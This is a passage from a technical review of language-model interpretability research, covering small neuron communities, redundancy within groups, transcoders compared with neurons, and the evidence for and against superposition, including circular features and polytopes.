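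The "an" community, six neurons in six layers between 2 and 14, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top word was "essential", but without the six neurons it was "crucial". Removing six random neurons instead made little difference. For a few prompts, mostly set expressions such as "to give you an example", the model still predicted a word beginning with a vowel when the community was removed. Keeping only the six neurons and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, left most predictions nearly unchanged.

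The method found thousands of other communities. One with nine neurons determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and one with seven neurons copies a file name from earlier in the prompt. An eight-neuron community adds numbers, and one with 42 neurons multiplies and divides, including when the model converts kilometres to miles.

A language model sorted the communities from one resolution into types. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of the communities. Grammar made up only 3%, but those communities covered 15% of the prompts that any community explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be wrong or too broad.

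### What the coverage figures mean

A community counts as explaining a prompt if it passes all three tests in at least one layer. Of the held-out prompts, 10.3% had such a community. The share fell to 8.7% when one community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve.

A small group of neurons, or community, "explains" a prompt if it and the always-on neurons can together replace everything the MLPs in those layers contribute at the last token. Attention, the other layers' MLPs and all earlier positions run normally during the tests, so the community accounts for only part of the prediction. A prompt can count as explained even if no one knows what the community does.

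Most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, and coverage fell from 9.9% to 2.9%. The shuffled groups still had some coverage because they consist of influential neurons, and because some combinations will pass by luck when there are thousands of communities and many sets of layers to test.

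The figures don't show that the other 90% of predictions need large numbers of neurons. The method uses only the last token, and at each resolution it assigns every neuron to one community, although a neuron may take part in several computations. It is also more likely to miss rare behaviours, because their neurons seldom appear together in the data.

### Redundancy within a group

To see how the six "an" neurons share the work, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts. They kept the other neurons in those layers at zero, apart from the always-on ones:

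| Community neurons left on | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, but the other five can compensate when it is removed. Someone who removed one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that none of the six mattered, even though removing all six changes the prediction on most prompts.

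The way a model turns logits into probabilities can produce this pattern even if every neuron always has the same effect on the logits. Suppose the wrong word's logit is 4 higher than the right word's without the contribution of six neurons, each of which raises the right word's logit by 2. If these are the only two words to choose from, the right word's probability is 99.97% with all six neurons, 99.75% with five, 88% with three, 50% with two and 12% with one. Removing the first neuron barely changes the probability because the right word's logit is still 6 higher than the wrong word's.

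Some groups have little redundancy. In the community that copies names from the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. A test of a group should therefore remove its neurons one at a time, in combinations and all together.

### Transcoders compared with neurons

If small groups of neurons can perform a computation, it is less clear what learned dictionaries add. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this question by searching 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to find latents whose input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. These latents were a minority of each dictionary, but they activated so often that they accounted for more than half of all latent activations in late layers. They were much rarer in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found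 the strongest signs of superposition.

Three further results suggest that these latents capture most of what a transcoder reliably learns about the MLP. The first two come from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

- Two transcoders with about 32,000 latents, trained from different random seeds, had about 9,800 latents in common, and 78% of those matched a neuron. With a million latents, they had 22,000 in common, of which 48% matched a neuron.
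- The transcoder's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) had a cosine of about 0.3 with the real layer's. The latents that matched neurons reached the same figure by themselves, and all the others together reached only 0.05.
- In a transcoder for Llama-3.1-8B, removing the latents that matched 28 known addition neurons lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. Feucht and colleagues had identified those neurons earlier in 2026, and Shilov and colleagues' attribution score also ranked 17 of them among the top 40 in their layer.

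Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLP's output with the contribution of only its most active neurons. This badly distorted the model's predictions until they trained a linear map to correct the replacement. The corrected version distorted the predictions less than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Transcoders may therefore use part of their capacity to reconstruct variation that hardly affects the model's predictions.

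Transcoder latents represented specific phrases better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the latent and the neuron that best detected it. The example that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's strongest example almost never did. The neurons still detected the phrases well on the test data (average AUROC 0.988), but like the "social security" neurons, they responded more strongly to other things. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their highest activations, but noticeably harder across the whole range.

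A latent can be valid even if it matches no single neuron. Some of the latents for "red" combined two to four neurons and had a clearer meaning than any of those neurons alone. The Jacobian comparison covers only small changes, and all 13 transcoders were for dense models, in which every token passes through the same neurons. For a late layer of such a model, it makes sense to try the neurons first and train a transcoder if they are too coarse.

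Some evidence also comes from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. According to a summary by Shilov and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The paper analyses subcircuits to work out what individual neurons do, and includes short descriptions that predict their strong activations. Cammarata, a co-author, has argued that much apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation across related patterns. Predicting strong activations only partly tests that idea, because it leaves out the weaker ones.

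### Ablation method and consistency

The size of a group depends on how the neurons outside it are ablated. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every sentence in a grammar dataset. Mean ablation leaves it at 5, so a circuit doesn't need to include it, but zero ablation removes its contribution, and the circuit may fail without it. Arora and colleagues mainly used mean ablation, so their 200 neurons are the ones that respond to differences between sentences. Shilov and colleagues used zero ablation but kept the always-on neurons, which only partly offsets the difference between the methods, so the sizes of their groups are not directly comparable.

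A group of neurons can pass an ablation test even if the neurons that matter change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how consistent these neurons are on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. The task circuit consisted of the neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets. In the median case, only about 4% of an example's neurons belonged to the task circuit. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78 to 89%, depending on the attribution method.

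Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of heads or blocks. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For heads and blocks, the difference was only 1 to 5 points, because the circuits for different tasks shared most of their heads or blocks. One exception was completing a sentence with the right person's name, where removing the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. These conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation.

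The choice of attribution method mattered more. Li and Subramani used RelP and a version of integrated gradients, and for the same task the two methods' neuron circuits shared only 16% of their combined neurons. The neurons found by one method are therefore candidates, and another method may find largely different ones. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE latents were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons.

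The two studies measure different things, so low consistency doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that communities recur across thousands of prompts. Ten percent of a model's neurons is at least 22,000, far more than any community contains, so a few dozen neurons that always recur would barely raise the average consistency. However, Li and Subramani also found low reuse in smaller circuits. Redundancy could be part of the reason, since the neurons in a group that contribute most may differ between examples. The tasks also differ in how uniform they are. Choosing a word after "an" is nearly the same problem every time, while two science questions may have little in common except their format.

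## What the results say about superposition

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition, because polysemantic neurons can have several other causes. Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the number of dimensions a network has, and from directions that reappear when researchers train new dictionaries. This evidence makes it likely that language models hold more interpretable directions than they have dimensions, but it does not establish that there is one correct list of features.

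### From polysemantic neurons to superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But finding such neurons does not prove that the layer has more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two other possible causes: features rotated away from the neurons' axes, and accidents of training.

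*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises the choice of axes. It cites a 2024 study of the image classifier ResNet-50 by Dreyer and colleagues, in which one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Orthogonal features that were rotated relative to the neuron axes would produce mixtures like these even if the layer had a dimension for every feature.

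If the rotation were arbitrary, the neurons' axes would be no more useful than any others. In their work on sparse probing, Gurnee and colleagues tested this in the first few layers of Pythia-1B. They trained probes for two-word phrases on the neurons' activations, before and after multiplying them by a random matrix. The probes generally had a lower loss on the original activations. Features in these layers are at least partly aligned with neurons, so arbitrary rotation can't be the whole explanation.

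Polysemanticity can also be an accident of training, which researchers call incidental polysemanticity. According to Haider and colleagues' summary of a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, a network's initial weights may happen to place a neuron near several concepts. Suppose each of 100 features settles on whichever of 1,000 neurons responded to it most at the start. There are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to do so, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused.

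According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

### Shared word form

Some neurons may look polysemantic because they respond to a word that has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this with pairs of sentences in which the target words had the same form, the same meaning, both or neither. The study took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus with human-labelled word meanings and measured the cosine similarity between the MLP activations at the two target words.

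In all nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only a word form were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. The averages for the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa used the ratio

R = (form only − meaning only) / (both − neither).

If form adds F to the similarity and meaning adds M, then R = (F − M)/(F + M). R is 0 when the two matter equally and 1 when only form matters. LLaMA-2-70B had an average R of 0.45, so form contributed about 2.6 times as much as meaning. The ratio for other models depended strongly on the layer:

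| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the models don't simply inherit the effect from their embeddings. However, R rises above its value for the embeddings only in the first layer, and only in models that read from left to right. R is lower in the later layers they list, which suggests that the models gradually separate the meanings.

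Some of the similarity is also unavoidable in a left-to-right model, because the context that reveals the word's meaning may come after it. BERT and ELECTRA process the whole sentence and still show the effect, so this is only part of the explanation.

The result probably accounts for a small share of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, 6.5% of the GPT-2 neurons it had flagged in layer 6 were no longer flagged. The average over the layers was 10.4%. They call this a conservative lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that best detect each word. Of the input pairs that activate flagged neurons, 57% have the same word form, but this figure applies only to a dataset made of ambiguous words.

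Between 18% and 36% of the SAE latents active on an ambiguous word also responded about equally to both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large barely reduced that share. But a latent that responds equally to both meanings of a word doesn't necessarily represent the word's form. One latent did so for 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be detecting any particular word. Each meaning also had only about ten sentences, so random variation could put many neurons and latents in the wrong category.

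Anyone describing a neuron should check whether its top examples share a word before concluding that it combines separate concepts. But word form can't explain a neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boars, or the early-layer neurons that respond to "social security" and many unrelated phrases. Ait Hou and Hwa do not deny that superposition exists.

### Generalisation across related patterns

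If Cammarata is right that much apparent polysemanticity is generalisation, a neuron could have one meaning that covers several things a person would list separately. For example, a neuron active on "Dear Sir", "Once upon a time" and the first line of a computer program may detect the beginning of a document, even though someone sorting these examples by topic would label them letters, fairy tales and code.

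This explanation partly fits some of the examples already described. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with marks around the edge, but that does not explain the response to tall birds. The Gemma neuron that responds to "transparent", "visible" and openness in communication could represent being open to view, but it is less clear why it also responds to "red".

This explanation needs to predict new cases before it is accepted, because a person or a language model can find a theme that connects almost any two things. If the neuron detects beginnings, it should also respond to "Ladies and gentlemen" at the start of a speech, and respond less to the same words in the middle of one. Neither prediction follows from a list of three topics. The explanation should also predict the neuron's weak activations.

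Another test is how the neuron affects the output. If the patterns it responds to belong together, its effect should be useful for each of them. In superposition, its effect may help with one feature and interfere with another, and other neurons have to cancel the interference. There is evidence that small groups of neurons can perform whole computations, which gives some support to Cammarata's view, because such groups would be harder to find if neurons had unrelated meanings. But a small group can also work if its neurons have unrelated uses that the task never involves.

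### The case for superposition

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is "ample evidence" for superposition. There are several kinds of evidence, and each supports superposition only to the extent that it differs from what we would see without superposition.

The size of GPT-2 small's vocabulary does not by itself show that the model uses superposition. Its 50,000 token vectors cannot all be orthogonal in 768 dimensions, so many of them must overlap, but each token could be a combination of properties that do have orthogonal directions, such as "plural" or "capitalised". Sixteen yes-or-no properties have 65,536 combinations, which is more than the number of tokens. Without superposition, a few hundred such properties would be enough to explain how the model distinguishes every token, which seems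 unlikely for a vocabulary full of names and rare words.

The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m. If interference causes much of a model's error, doubling the model's width should therefore halve that part of the error. In a 2025 study described by Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues connect this rule to the losses of open language models. They treat each token as a feature and look only at the geometry of the output matrix, so their study doesn't show that the middle layers are in superposition. Loss might also fall with width for reasons other than superposition, so a good fit is weaker evidence than an experiment.

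In small artificial networks, researchers can test the effects of superposition by giving every feature its own dimension. Stevinson and colleagues did this in 2026 with classifiers. When a classifier had more classes than dimensions, small changes to the input could make it choose the wrong class, and the most effective changes closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between the feature directions (cosine 0.92 to 0.97). When it had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This clearly demonstrates interference, but no one has run an equivalent test on a large language model.

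**Adding neurons.** Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, most of all where neurons had been handling the most features. Dividing the connections at random worked almost as well as choosing how to divide them. This suggests that a shortage of neurons contributes to polysemanticity, because adding neurons should make little difference if rotation were the only cause. But changing the connections may also have helped in other ways.

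Elhage and colleagues suggested in their toy-model work that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because they can add neurons without running all of them on every token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

**Phrases spread over several neurons.** The three neurons whose sum identifies "social security" behave as superposition predicts. They are active together, which rules out a union, but Shi and colleagues note that the neurons could still represent finer properties that occur together in the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues did not try to determine whether the layer held more features than neurons.

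**Overcomplete dictionaries.** In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, even the least stable kind of SAE had about 8,500 latents that reappeared in almost every run, or 11 for each of the model's 768 dimensions. A random model had almost no such latents, so they reflect something GPT-2 learned. This is probably the best evidence for superposition from a real language model. If superposition were false, we might expect a large dictionary to find at most 768 reproducible directions and leave the other latents dead or unstable.

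But an SAE can also learn reproducible latents for combinations of properties. In the example with sixteen properties, an SAE with 65,536 latents could reconstruct every token exactly, using one active latent per token, even though the model had only sixteen orthogonal features. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether a much smaller set of properties can account for the latents. If so, changing one property, such as "plural", should change the model's behaviour in the same way for many tokens.

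In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found pairs of SAE latents in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small that seem unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. They designed interventions from the patterns that the two models shared. These interventions also shifted the predictions of larger Llama and Gemma models in predictable ways, without access to those models' internals.

If the overlaps were accidents of initialisation, they would differ between models and the interventions should not transfer. The result is therefore good evidence against incidental polysemanticity as the main cause of these patterns. Whether it favours superposition is less clear. In their poster, Gong and colleagues attribute the patterns to stable "semantic associations", and two latents may interfere because the models have learned a real connection between them that people don't notice. That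 would be closer to Cammarata's explanation. Superposition can also produce similar overlaps in different models. The toy network arranged its features according to which ones occurred together, and similar training texts contain similar co-occurrences.

One could separate these explanations by checking whether the interference helps predict text. A learned association should improve predictions on ordinary text, so removing the interference should raise the loss. Removing interference that results only from a lack of space should lower the loss or leave it unchanged.

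### A useful dictionary or a list of true features

The claim that a model is in superposition has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a large set of overlapping directions, with only a few active at a time, usefully describes the activations. The strong version is that the model has a definite list of features, longer than its number of dimensions, and that a good enough method would find it.

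The sixteen properties show why evidence for the weak claim may not support the strong one. If we write each property as +1 for yes and −1 for no, a token's vector has a dot product of 16 with itself and at most 14 with any other token's vector. A neuron with that vector as its weights and a bias of −15 outputs 1 for its own token and 0 for every other token. We can describe the same activations exactly as either sixteen orthogonal features that always have a value, or 65,536 overlapping features of which one is active at a time. We can't tell from the activations which set of features the model uses, although we might find out by checking whether later layers respond to single properties or to whole tokens.

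What counts as a represented feature also depends on how the model can read it. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions: the directions overlap, and a single decoder of a specified kind can recover every feature accurately enough. Suppose two independent, non-negative features share one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. A linear decoder can explain at most half the variance of each. But if the features are rarely active together, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, both almost perfectly, so the dimension holds two features under a ReLU decoder but only one under a linear decoder.

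A loose definition of a feature makes features too easy to find. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hänni and colleagues about a single MLP layer with random weights. If the layer is wide enough and few inputs are active, a linear probe can detect whether any given pair of inputs is active together. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 such pairs, and the network was not trained to represent any of them. Evidence that a probe can read more properties than a layer has neurons is therefore not enough to show that the model uses those properties.

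Results from dictionaries support the weak claim. SAEs with many more latents than dimensions reconstruct activations well, and some of their latents affect the output as expected from their weights. But no one dictionary should be treated as the definite list of features, because many latents change with the random seed and others split when the dictionary grows. Current SAEs may still recover part of a definite list. The latents that reappear across seeds are the best candidates for that list, but because SAEs are trained to use sparse combinations, they could make the same mistakes with every seed.

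The weak claim is enough for many purposes. A researcher can use a latent to detect fraud or steer a model's tone without knowing whether the model has exactly that feature. But the weak claim does not justify counting a model's features, or concluding that a model lacks a concept because no latent matches it.

### Circles and other multi-dimensional features

Both claims usually assume that each feature has one direction and a strength. According to Shi and colleagues, superposition requires this only of the features in question, so the same model could represent other information differently.

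The best-known exceptions are days, months and years. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange them in circles within two-dimensional planes, and that patching these planes changes the models' answers on two tasks. For the days of the week, neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), the readings along Monday's direction are:

| Day | Reading along Monday's direction | Reading at right angles |
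|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A difference of means between Monday and the other days would find Monday's direction, and a threshold of 0.8 would detect Monday perfectly. But the usual tests could mislead. Removing that direction would leave the last column, in which all seven days still have different values, so the model might still answer correctly, and someone could wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the direction. Steering from Thursday towards Monday in a straight line would also move the activation close to the centre of the circle, where it represents no day.

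To find a circle, a researcher can compute the mean activation for each day of the week, apply PCA to the seven means and plot the first two components. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders if direction doesn't matter, so calendar order is unlikely to be a coincidence. The next step is to patch or remove both coordinates together. To change the day, the researcher can replace the pair with another day's coordinates or rotate it.

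Ordinary features can also form a circle. The toy network arranges five separate features in a pentagon because it has only two dimensions for them. Shi and colleagues report that the interpretation of the circles in language models is therefore contested. It would suggest a truly circular feature if points between two days had a sensible meaning, or if the model added days by rotating the vector. Separate features should be able to vary in strength independently.

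Curved features, or manifolds, are more general. Shi and colleagues describe a counting task in which the model represents a number by its position along a curve. On a straight line, a neuron with one threshold can detect "more than 40" but not "exactly 40". If the line bends enough, as the circle of days does, a single threshold can pick out one value.

An SAE tends to cover such a curve with many latents, each active over a short stretch. Their descriptions might be "about 30", "about 35" and "about 40", and a larger dictionary would divide the curve more finely. Counting these latents as separate features would be a mistake. Researchers should look for groups of latents that lie in the same few dimensions and become active in order as some quantity changes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that sparse coding can still help find such features. If the quantity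 is known, the mean activation at each value gives the curve directly, and steering should follow the curve instead of adding a single fixed vector.

### Polytopes and stable regions

A different proposal is that meaning belongs to regions of activation space. In a ReLU network, each combination of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region, called a polytope, in which the network computes one affine map. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* summarises the 2022 argument of Black and colleagues that a region can have a single meaning even where directions are polysemantic.

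The boundaries explain why the same direction can have different effects. If a neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − 1), adding 0.5 to h₁ has no effect on its activation when h₁ starts at 0, but raises it by 0.5 when h₁ starts at 2. An experiment with one prompt would therefore miss this difference, and averaging over many prompts could hide it. Researchers should test a direction from many starting points and at several strengths, then check whether the cases where it fails share a feature, such as the same inactive neurons.

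Polytopes are less convenient to work with than directions. A layer with thousands of neurons has far too many polytopes to describe one by one, so researchers would have to group them, perhaps by clustering texts by which neurons they activate. Most current language models also use smooth activation functions, which don't create sharp boundaries between polytopes.

A stable region is an area of activation space where moving the activation barely changes the model's output until it crosses the edge, when the output changes abruptly. If activation space has such regions, a steering vector too short to leave one will seem to do nothing, and a gradient measured in the middle will underestimate the effect of a step that crosses the edge. Gemma's response to steering away from code fences looks somewhat like this, since the fence always appeared below one strength and never above a slightly higher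 one. But the generated text shows only the chosen tokens, so a smooth change in probability can also look like a sudden switch. Measuring the probabilities at each strength would distinguish the two. When steering from within a stable region, researchers should report the distance to the edge along the steering direction as well as the effect of crossing it.
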